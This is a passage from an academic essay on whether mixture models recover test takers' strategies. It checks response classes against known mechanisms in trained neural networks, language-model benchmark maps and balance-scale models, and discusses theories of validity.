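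To avoid mistaking a chance difference for a missed mechanism, the researcher could look for a difference in half of the networks, write down the signature it implies, and test that signature on the other half.

### Mechanisms without classes

When networks with clearly different mechanisms all fall into one response class, the test may have lacked items that separate them, or their answers may differ too little for a mixture model to detect the groups. Frick and colleagues also simulated the second case, using two groups for whom two of the 20 items differed in difficulty, one in each direction. When the groups had the same abilities, even the better versions of the model rarely found two classes until the difference reached about three units. At that difference, people of average ability solved one of the items about 75% of the time in one group and 13% in the other. More such items would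 have helped, but many real differences between mechanisms are probably smaller than this.

The BIC can also be too strict. In the most flexible version that Frick and colleagues tried, each extra class needed 18 more parameters just to describe its total scores. With that version, the BIC usually selected one class even when the two groups differed by four units on both items.

Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing the two mechanism groups directly. The internal evidence already identifies the groups, which a mixture model has to infer from the answers. Suppose the 26 A networks solve one item 90% of the time and the 74 B networks solve it 70% of the time. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors. If several items show differences that ability does not explain, the answers contain information about the mechanism that the mixture model did not recover. More networks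 or more items of the same kind should then help.

If the groups do not differ on any item, testing more networks won't help, and the researcher needs new items for which the two mechanisms predict different answers. If the groups still give the same answers on those, the internal labels are doubtful. The supposed mechanisms may be two descriptions of the same computation, since a single network can have many valid explanations. Some networks may also use both mechanisms, so that neither label describes them properly. Exchanging parts of the two circuits within one network, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for copying, would help show whether the difference matters.

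### Classes that cut across the mechanisms

In the last row of the results table, each class contains half the networks with each mechanism. Classes like these may still reflect a real difference between the networks, such as how well they read word problems, which wrong answers they tend to give or which parent they came from. If that difference affects the answers more than the mechanism does, a two-class model will tend to separate the networks by it rather than by mechanism.

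Fitting more classes might then separate the networks by both mechanism and reading skill. With two mechanisms and two levels of reading skill, four classes could correspond to the four combinations, and the researcher could merge them in pairs to recover either grouping. Fitting four classes would need many more networks than fitting two. The researcher would also have to use the written predictions to justify the merging, because with four classes it is easy to find a pairing that resembles the mechanisms.

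It is often simpler to check the classes against properties the researcher has recorded, such as training data, size, parent network and answer format. If the classes follow one of these properties, the researcher can next train networks with every combination of that property and mechanism. If no recorded property explains the classes, they could be two ability groups or the result of several abilities that vary by degree. *The Impact of Multidimensionality on Extraction of Latent Classes* reports simulations in which mixture Rasch models tended to find more classes than there were abilities.

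A class can also consist of networks that did not really attempt the items. Psychologists who want to detect careless respondents sometimes fit a class whose answers do not depend on the items. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* treats whether the members of such a class were in fact careless as a separate question from when the class can be separated from the others. Networks that ignore the answer format could form a similar class whatever their mechanism, and reading a few of their raw answers would usually show that they had ignored it.

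Wrong internal labels would also produce a cross-cutting pattern. If the labels were no better than random, even perfect classes would appear unrelated to the mechanisms. Before concluding that the mixture model is wrong, the researcher should confirm that the labels predict the results of a new patching experiment.

### A map of 1,348 language models

A large analysis of published language models shows how strongly answers can follow something other than the method of solving an item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used the right-or-wrong scores of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They did not fit a mixture. Their statistical model places language models and items on a two-dimensional map and assumes that

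log odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness − distance,

where the distance is that between the language model and the item on the map. Items lie close together if similar language models do unexpectedly well on them. Nothing on the map belongs to a class, and the study did not examine mechanisms. But the map shows the kind of structure that a mixture model might turn into classes.

Much of that structure reflected the items' correct answers. The Navigation task, for example, formed two clusters, one with the 145 items whose correct answer was "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Luo and colleagues measured this pattern by taking each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counting how many had the same correct answer. On a scale where 0 is what random labelling would give and 1 means that all the neighbours match, yes-or-no items scored 0.96,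 while ordinary multiple-choice items, whose correct answer is a letter, scored 0.37.

On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles, the language model BgGPT solved all 122 items with the answer "Yes" and none of the 128 with the answer "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. BgGPT would get this result by always answering "Yes", and Hebrew-Gemma by always answering "No", so their opposite scores need not mean that they used different strategies to solve the puzzles. Luo and colleagues could not confirm that the models answered this way because the data contain only right-or-wrong scores.

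The scoring method also affected the map. An evaluator can compare the probabilities a language model gives to the full text of each option, or only to labels such as A and B. Luo and colleagues tried both methods, with the same prompts, on another 2,399 items from four benchmarks. With 17 language models, scoring the labels increased the clustering of items with the same correct answer by 0.06 on the same scale (95% interval 0.04 to 0.09). The increase is small, and part of it could be due to labels being shorter than option texts. Showing the labels while still scoring the text did not increase the clustering.

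A fixed preference for certain letters does not explain most of the choices. When Luo and colleagues changed the labels but kept the options in the same order, the language models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19% of the time. Because the order did not change, the models may still have preferred certain positions.

Luo and colleagues then added terms for each language model's tendency to do better on items with a particular correct answer. The score for yes-or-no items fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when this tendency could differ between tasks. Some drop was inevitable because the new terms describe exactly what the score measures, so the effect on the rankings is more informative. A version of Phi-3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by 14 correct answers overall, although on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Leaving the estimated answer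 tendencies out of the models' scores moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th.

The adjusted ranking may not be better than the unadjusted one. In the evaluation with four benchmarks, the ranking from label scoring had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from scoring the text without labels, and a similar adjustment lowered it to 0.88. The answer terms may have removed some real differences in skill, because items with different correct answers can also differ in content.

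The correct answers did not explain all of the map's structure. In a sample of 100 language models, adding the map to a statistical model that already had a term for each task and correct answer improved its predictions of held-out scores in all ten tests. The remaining structure could come from different strategies, different skills, or shared parent models. Researchers fitting a mixture to such data should add the answer terms before choosing the number of classes. For yes-or-no items, researchers can also test the classes directly by rewording each question so that the correct answer changes from "Yes" to "No" and checking whether the language models stay in the same classes.

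## What the comparison shows about the validity of mixture models

In the worked example, classes and mechanisms agreed for 93 of 100 networks. Whether agreement like this makes the mixture model valid depends on the sense of "valid". Psychologists use at least three, and evidence from inside the networks matters more for some than for others. What the result would imply about people is a separate question. Psychologists have argued about a version of it since the 1990s, using small neural networks that predict how a balance scale will tip.

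### What makes a response class valid

In 2004 the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a causal account of validity. As summarised in *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a measure is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure is present and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. For a strategy class, this means that test takers must use different procedures, and this difference must cause the difference in their answers.

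Psychologists can seldom show either of these things directly in people, but researchers can show both in a network. If ablating a carrying component moves a network from the full-carry class to the one-step class, as in the earlier test, the mechanism causes the class membership. On the causal account, such evidence comes close to establishing validity. The 93 matches alone would not, because the mechanism and the answers might share a cause.

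*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* provides some evidence for Borsboom's condition about presence but none for his condition about cause. Language models received a student's answers to one questionnaire and predicted the student's answers to others. Probes recovered information about those other answers from the models' internal activity. In the smallest model, the probes' predictions exaggerated the correlations between questionnaire scales (a slope of 1.47, where 1 matches the 272 students in the data), while the model's own answers understated them (0.52). A control with artificial data showed that the probes themselves inflate such slopes. The paper concludes that the information is present, but not that the models' answers depend on it.

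The causal account can also accept classes that a statistician might dismiss, such as a pair that only separates weak sorting networks from strong ones. The weak networks score low because they use a single-stage mechanism. Their low scores would therefore be a valid sign of that mechanism, provided that nothing else, such as shorter training, made some two-stage networks equally weak.

In their inferential account, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of test scores, not of the test itself, and the professional standards for testing do the same. On this view, evidence from inside an AI model counts as response-process evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains that Kane treats an interpretation as a series of inferences, each needing evidence in proportion to what it claims.

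The same classes can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. Someone who wants to know which sorting networks will fail on lists of 128 numbers could use the response classes without knowing any mechanism, after checking them on a sample of such lists. A teacher using the classes to decide which pupils need a lesson on carrying needs evidence that those pupils really leave out carries. The teacher should also consider what happens to pupils put in the wrong group, since Messick counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity.

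The third and oldest account comes from Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a psychological attribute gets its meaning from its relations to other attributes and to things people can observe. They called these relations a nomological network. Embretson used such relations when she checked her classes against verbal ability and solving times. On this account, a match between classes and mechanisms adds a relation to the network, and a mismatch might lead a researcher to revise another part of it.

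### Whether a web of relations is enough

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He mainly objects to Borsboom's causal account because nobody has made clear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning or morality, as opposed to behaving as if it did. A defender of that account could point to circuits inside the model, but Freiesleben considers those findings too fragmentary, since they mostly concern narrow matters such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. He would want robust links between internal structures and complex capabilities before accepting that the capabilities exist in Borsboom's sense.

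A defender could also say that nobody should claim to measure an attribute that does not exist. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because people find capabilities useful for describing and predicting a model's behaviour. The causal account would hardly differ from Cronbach and Meehl's if it were weakened to identify a capability with the behaviour itself. A model's behaviour on one task does not cause its behaviour on another, so only the correlations would remain.

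Freiesleben objects that the inferential account explains how to justify conclusions from a score but gives little help in working out what the score measures. Kane himself accepted that theoretical attributes usually need a network of relations behind them. Freiesleben would start from an established theory of human abilities, which predicts that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would then build tests for narrow tasks, combine them into scores for broader capabilities, and check whether the scores correlate where the theory predicts. Such testing is easier with language models than with people, who cannot sit hundreds of tests.

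If the correlations differ from what the theory predicts, either the tests or the theory could be flawed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because machine-learning researchers have little experience validating them.

Freiesleben's case is persuasive for broad capabilities, but less so for strategies on narrow tasks. We can define carrying a digit, or finding the next number in a list with one layer of attention, by describing the steps, without reference to how the strategy relates to working memory. Addition is also on his own list of behaviours for which researchers have found mechanisms. For tasks like these, researchers can often meet Borsboom's conditions, and it does little harm that the inferential account doesn't address meaning.

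Correlations between scores can also fail to reveal a difference between mechanisms. The sorting networks with two attention heads per layer all sorted long lists, whichever mechanism they used, so adding more tests of that kind to the web would not show the difference. Freiesleben argues that if a causal structure exists, its observable consequences will include systematic correlations. For a difference in strategy, this holds only if the tests contain items on which the strategies lead to different responses.

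This reply to Freiesleben has limits. Even for addition, some researchers describe GPT-J's mechanism as trigonometry and others as a bag of heuristics, so internal evidence can be decisive only after the researcher has chosen a level of description. The reply also doesn't apply to mixture models fitted to data from broad tests, such as the PISA data described earlier. Nobody knows the mechanisms behind most answers to such tests, in people or in language models, so a web of relations may be the best evidence available.

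### Classes that only predict

On an instrumentalist view, a response class is a device for predicting answers, and if it predicts well, it doesn't need to correspond to any mechanism inside the test takers. Freiesleben comes close to this view in defending talk of capabilities on the grounds that it is useful. A realist thinks the classes should correspond to a real division among the test takers.

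Rijmen and De Boeck proved that differences of degree and a mixture of classes can describe the same answers. When they do, a realist has to ask which description is true of the people. An instrumentalist can avoid that hard question and use whichever description is more convenient, losing nothing if both predict the same answers.

The difference matters when somebody wants to change how test takers perform. In the earlier constructed example, Anna's class predicts her answers equally well whether its members share strategy A or a knowledge of farming words. Suppose a teacher shows her strategy B and when to use it. If the class reflects strategy, her chance of a correct answer on items 3 and 4 should rise from 0.3 to about 0.9. If it reflects vocabulary, the lesson will not help, but a list of sailing terms will.

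An instrumentalist can reasonably answer that this is one more thing a good class should predict correctly. But the teacher has to choose a lesson before seeing its effect, and the answers to the test items do not help with that choice, whereas evidence about the process would. The more kinds of change an instrumentalist wants to predict, the more the evidence they need resembles what a realist asks for.

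### Latent classes in balance-scale networks

In their long argument about the balance scale, psychologists have already applied latent class analysis to the answers of neural networks, to test whether the networks behaved as if they followed the same rules as children. Dandurand and Shultz (2009), in *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, describe two views of such rules. One is that children use rules, which they hold in mind and apply. The other is that children only follow rules, meaning that a rule approximately describes their behaviour but the underlying process is graded.

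The psychologist James McClelland built a network of the graded kind in 1989, which Schapiro and McClelland describe in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*. The network receives the number of blocks and their distance from the centre on each side. Two of its four hidden units process only the number of blocks, and the other two process only the distances. The network combines their activity to predict whether the beam tips left, tips right or stays level. Its training includes many extra problems in which the distances are equal, so it learns to use the number of blocks first. Training changes the network's connections in small steps, and nobody programmed a rule into it.

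*Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, the earliest comparison, found that latent class models fitted children's answers but not answers simulated with McClelland's network. Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not characterise the network's behaviour. This result favours latent class analysis, because the method did not describe a graded process as a set of rules.

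The results were more mixed for another kind of network, which adds hidden units as it learns. *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen, 2007) reports that latent class analysis recovered some of the rules people follow, along with others that had never been seen in people. The networks also seemed unable to master the correct rule, which requires multiplying the number of blocks by their distance.

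Shultz and Takane (2007), in *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, replied that the method itself could have produced the unfamiliar rules. In their simulations with networks and artificial data, latent class analysis tended to find small, unreliable classes that were hard to interpret, and they recommended discounting such classes. Van der Maas and colleagues answered with new simulations in which the method detected small classes reliably.

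Both sides could be right, because a method can detect small classes when they exist and still report others that don't. It would help to check whether the networks in one of the unfamiliar classes Quinlan and colleagues found share a computation that the other networks lack. More simulations of answers would not show whether those classes exist.

The dispute about the correct rule depends on a small number of problems. With up to five blocks and five pegs on each side, there are 625 possible problems. Dandurand and Shultz count only 52 that a child or network cannot solve by adding blocks and distance instead of multiplying them, so a network that only adds would solve the other 573, or about 92%. Some earlier researchers had credited networks with the correct rule when they solved 80% of a test.

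Shultz and others also built networks that could recruit a ready-made component for comparing the two products. These networks did reach the correct rule, according to both the 80% criterion and latent class analysis. The class analysis was therefore consistent with a relevant mechanism that the researchers knew about because they had supplied it. This is encouraging, but one clear-cut rule that researchers put into the networks is an easy case.

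### Rule-like scores from a graded process

Schapiro and McClelland asked whether a graded process can produce scores that look like discrete rules. They compared McClelland's 1989 network with data from 314 children aged six to ten, whom Jansen and van der Maas had tested. Some of the problems had the same number of blocks on each side but at different distances. A child following Rule I would wrongly answer "level" to these problems, while Rule II leads to the correct answer. On six such problems, the children's scores clustered at zero and six, which suggests two distinct groups. But the network's scores also clustered at zero and six.

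A simplified constructed model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a test taker's tendency to choose the correct side is

1 / (1 + exp(−s · d)),

where d is the difference in distance, counted in pegs, and s is the test taker's sensitivity to distance. A sensitivity of zero gives 0.5, which stands for a level beam. As in McClelland's network, the test taker names a side only if this number exceeds 2/3, so s · d has to be greater than ln 2, or about 0.69.

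| Sensitivity | 1 peg | 2 pegs | 3 pegs | 4 pegs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Level | Level | Level | Level |
| 0.3 | Level | Level | Correct | Correct |
| 0.8 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

In all six problems of the experiment, the distances differed by two pegs. In the simplified model, everyone with a sensitivity below about 0.35 gets all six wrong and everyone above it gets all six right. Even if sensitivity were spread evenly over the population, the scores would fall into two groups with nobody in between, and latent class analysis would find two classes that match Rule I and Rule II exactly. Only problems where the distances differ by other amounts would reveal people like the one in the middle row.

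Jansen and van der Maas included a series of problems in which the gap grew and then shrank again, to look for signs of an abrupt change of rule. Some children began to answer correctly as the gap grew and stayed correct to the end (a sudden jump). Others went back to answering "level", but only at a smaller gap than where they had started to answer correctly (hysteresis). Researchers had treated hysteresis in particular as sufficient evidence of a discontinuous change.

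The 1989 network showed neither pattern because nothing in it could change during a test. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and let the network adjust its attention to blocks and to distance after each of its own answers, both of which are still graded processes. They tested 30 such networks at 56 points in training, which gave 1,680 test sessions.

| Pattern as the gap grew and shrank | Children | Extended network |
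|---|---|---|
| "Level" throughout (Rule I) | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Correct throughout (Rule II) | 32.5% | 51.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Correct only above the same gap in both directions | 3.5% | 5.5% |

The remaining children and sessions showed other patterns or had missing answers. These figures show that a graded process can produce sudden jumps and hysteresis, so neither proves that a child has switched rules. They do not show that children's processing is graded, and the children made some changes that the network hardly ever made. Between a pretest and a posttest, 6.7% of the children went straight from the typical Rule I score to the typical Rule II score, compared with 0.4% of the network's sessions. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules, and they think people who apply the correct rule probably multiply deliberately.

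Hofman and colleagues compared the two views by fitting a rule-based latent class model, a model in which children weigh blocks and distance by degree, and a hybrid of the two. The rule-based model best fitted the paper-and-pencil answers, and the hybrid best fitted those from the online game. Children may therefore use rules on paper and something more graded in the game.

Schapiro and McClelland did not use latent class analysis, partly because its results depend on the analyst's choices. Jansen and van der Maas found that the share of children in the Rule II class fell from 39% on the pretest to 32% on the posttest, although the children's scores improved. Their analyses of the two tests defined the classes differently. When Schapiro and McClelland applied the pretest classes to both tests, the share rose from 39% to 50%. With the posttest classes, it rose from 24% to 32%.

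The ability term in a mixture item response model would help with graded differences on some problems but not others. It would help with the equal-block problems, because a larger gap would make an item easier. It would not help with problems in which the side with more blocks goes down although the other side's blocks are farther out. A child who ignores distance gets these right, and a child who is becoming sensitive to distance may start to get them wrong. In the children's data, scores on these problems correlated negatively with scores on the other types. A single ability cannot explain that pattern, so a mixture Rasch model could find two classes even if the children differed only by degree. Rijmen and De Boeck's warning about item sets that shift in opposite directions applies here too.

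Even if the process is graded, "Rule I" can still accurately describe a strategy, because a network with almost no sensitivity to distance does decide by comparing the numbers of blocks. The graded account implies only that there is no natural boundary between Rule I and Rule II. A researcher could test whether a network's sensitivity to distance is graded by gradually weakening the output of its distance units. A network that applies Rule II as a single rule should start to fail on all the equal-block problems at about the same point, while one with graded sensitivity should fail on the smallest gaps first. In the simplified model, halving a sensitivity of 0.8 causes errors only when the gap is one peg.

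### What carries over to people

A match between response classes and mechanisms in networks could support three claims about mixture models. The most modest is that these models can recover strategies when test takers have them. Simulations already suggest this, but they often generate the answers from a mixture model, so the model's assumptions are true from the start. Trained networks aren't designed to meet those assumptions, so one careful match would show that the method can work on answers that weren't generated to fit it.

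A stronger claim is that mixture models recover strategies under the conditions of human testing. A psychologist may have 20 items and a few hundred people, some of whom get bored, misread items or change their method halfway through. A match between classes and mechanisms in networks that answered 1,000 items without a lapse is weak evidence for this claim. The comparison could support it if researchers gave the networks a test of similar length and made their answers similarly noisy.

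The third claim is that a particular class of people shares a strategy. Machine evidence cannot establish this, however good the match, because the claim's probability also depends on how common distinct strategies are among people taking that kind of test. Suppose a mixture model finds two classes in 90% of samples that contain two strategies and in 20% of samples that contain one. If half of all human samples contain two strategies, a two-class result is correct about 82% of the time. If only one in ten does, it is correct about 33% of the time. Experiments on networks could provide the 90% and 20% figures, but only studies of people can show how common distinct strategies are.

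Reynolds points out that two inferences can each have good support and still not connect, because the conclusion of the first may not be the premise that the second needs. Here, one study would infer mechanisms from the answers of networks, and another would infer classes from the answers of people. Both would use the word "strategy", but the test takers, the conditions and the evidence for the strategies all differ. To connect the studies, a psychologist would still need evidence about how the people in the class solved the items.

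Researchers can use networks to check a mixture model without assuming that the networks think like people. Lin rightly sets the heaviest burden of proof for studies that use a language model's internal processes to explain human thought. Checking a mixture model requires less proof because the mixture model receives only a table of answers. The networks' answers therefore need only share the statistical features of human answers, such as the amount of noise and the spread of ability.

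A mixture model's failure on networks may generalise to people more readily than its success. Networks are favourable test takers because they don't tire and can answer any number of items. If a mixture model reports two strategies when all the networks use one, it has failed under good conditions and is unlikely to do better under the less controlled conditions of human testing. A success, however, might depend on those good conditions. A single failure also refutes the general assumption that well-fitting classes are strategies, which no single success could prove.

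However, a mixture model's failure on AI models is evidence about its use with people only if the cause could also occur in people. A mixture model that splits graded sensitivity to distance into two rules could do the same with children, because children may also have a threshold below which they call the beam level. Many other causes occur only in machines, such as a sample that contains hundreds of near-copies of one parent model. Lin cites a study in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences of language models. If response classes followed such labels, language models would need more careful testing, but there would be little reason to doubt classes found in people.

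Mixture models could also be more likely to fail on networks than on people because schools teach people some strategies explicitly. Dandurand and Shultz think most people who know the multiplication rule for the balance scale learned it from instruction. Taught rules may be more distinct from each other than the mechanisms that networks develop on their own, and so easier for a mixture model to separate.

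### A study with known mechanisms and a human test

The balance scale would be a good task for a study connecting the two literatures. Psychologists have data from many children, the networks can be very small, and the candidate strategies yield precise predictions. The researcher would train several thousand networks and sort them by mechanism. Some would be graded networks like McClelland's, and others would learn to imitate Rule I, Rule II, the addition rule or the correct rule.

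A network may give the answers a rule predicts but compute them another way, so the researcher would have to confirm each network's mechanism with interventions. Replacing a network's result for one side of the beam, as described earlier for the girl who might add or multiply, would distinguish those two rules. Weakening the distance units would help identify the graded networks.

Another researcher, who doesn't know the mechanisms, would receive only the answers, from samples about as large as those in studies of children. A sample could have 314 test takers, as in Jansen and van der Maas's experiment, each answering the same 40 or so problems. Each test taker should be a separately trained network. Schapiro and McClelland's 1,680 sessions came from only 30 networks, which was enough to compare patterns but would make a mixture model's results seem far more certain than they are.

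The networks' answers should also be about as inconsistent as children's. In Schapiro and McClelland's tables, about 59% of children got exactly the same score on the pretest and the posttest, which had the same types of problem. Their extended network was too consistent, at about 78%, so the researcher could add noise until the figures matched. Noise alone would not imitate the children perfectly, because they also learned a little during the experiment, which probably caused some of their inconsistency.

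The researcher would draw many samples from each of three populations, one with only graded networks, one with users of two distinct rules, and one with both kinds. For each sample, the other researcher would fit latent class models, mixture item response models and a graded model like the one Hofman and colleagues used, and report how many strategies the sample seems to contain. With 200 samples per population, an error rate of 20% would have a standard error of about three percentage points.

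Half of the samples should come from a test in which all the distance problems have the same gap, and half from a test with several gaps. If the simplified model above is roughly right, the single-gap test should often produce two apparent rules in the purely graded population, and the test with several gaps should do so less often. Psychologists could then check which kind of test existing studies of children used. Classes found with single-gap tests would become doubtful, however well they fit the data.

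If the mixture models did well on the test with several gaps, they would have recovered known strategies from a human test, with human sample sizes and roughly human noise. That would support using them with children on the balance scale, and less strongly on division problems or spatial tests, where the strategies and items differ. Psychologists would still have to check response times or written explanations for any particular class of children, but they would know how often the same analysis had been wrong when the strategies were known.
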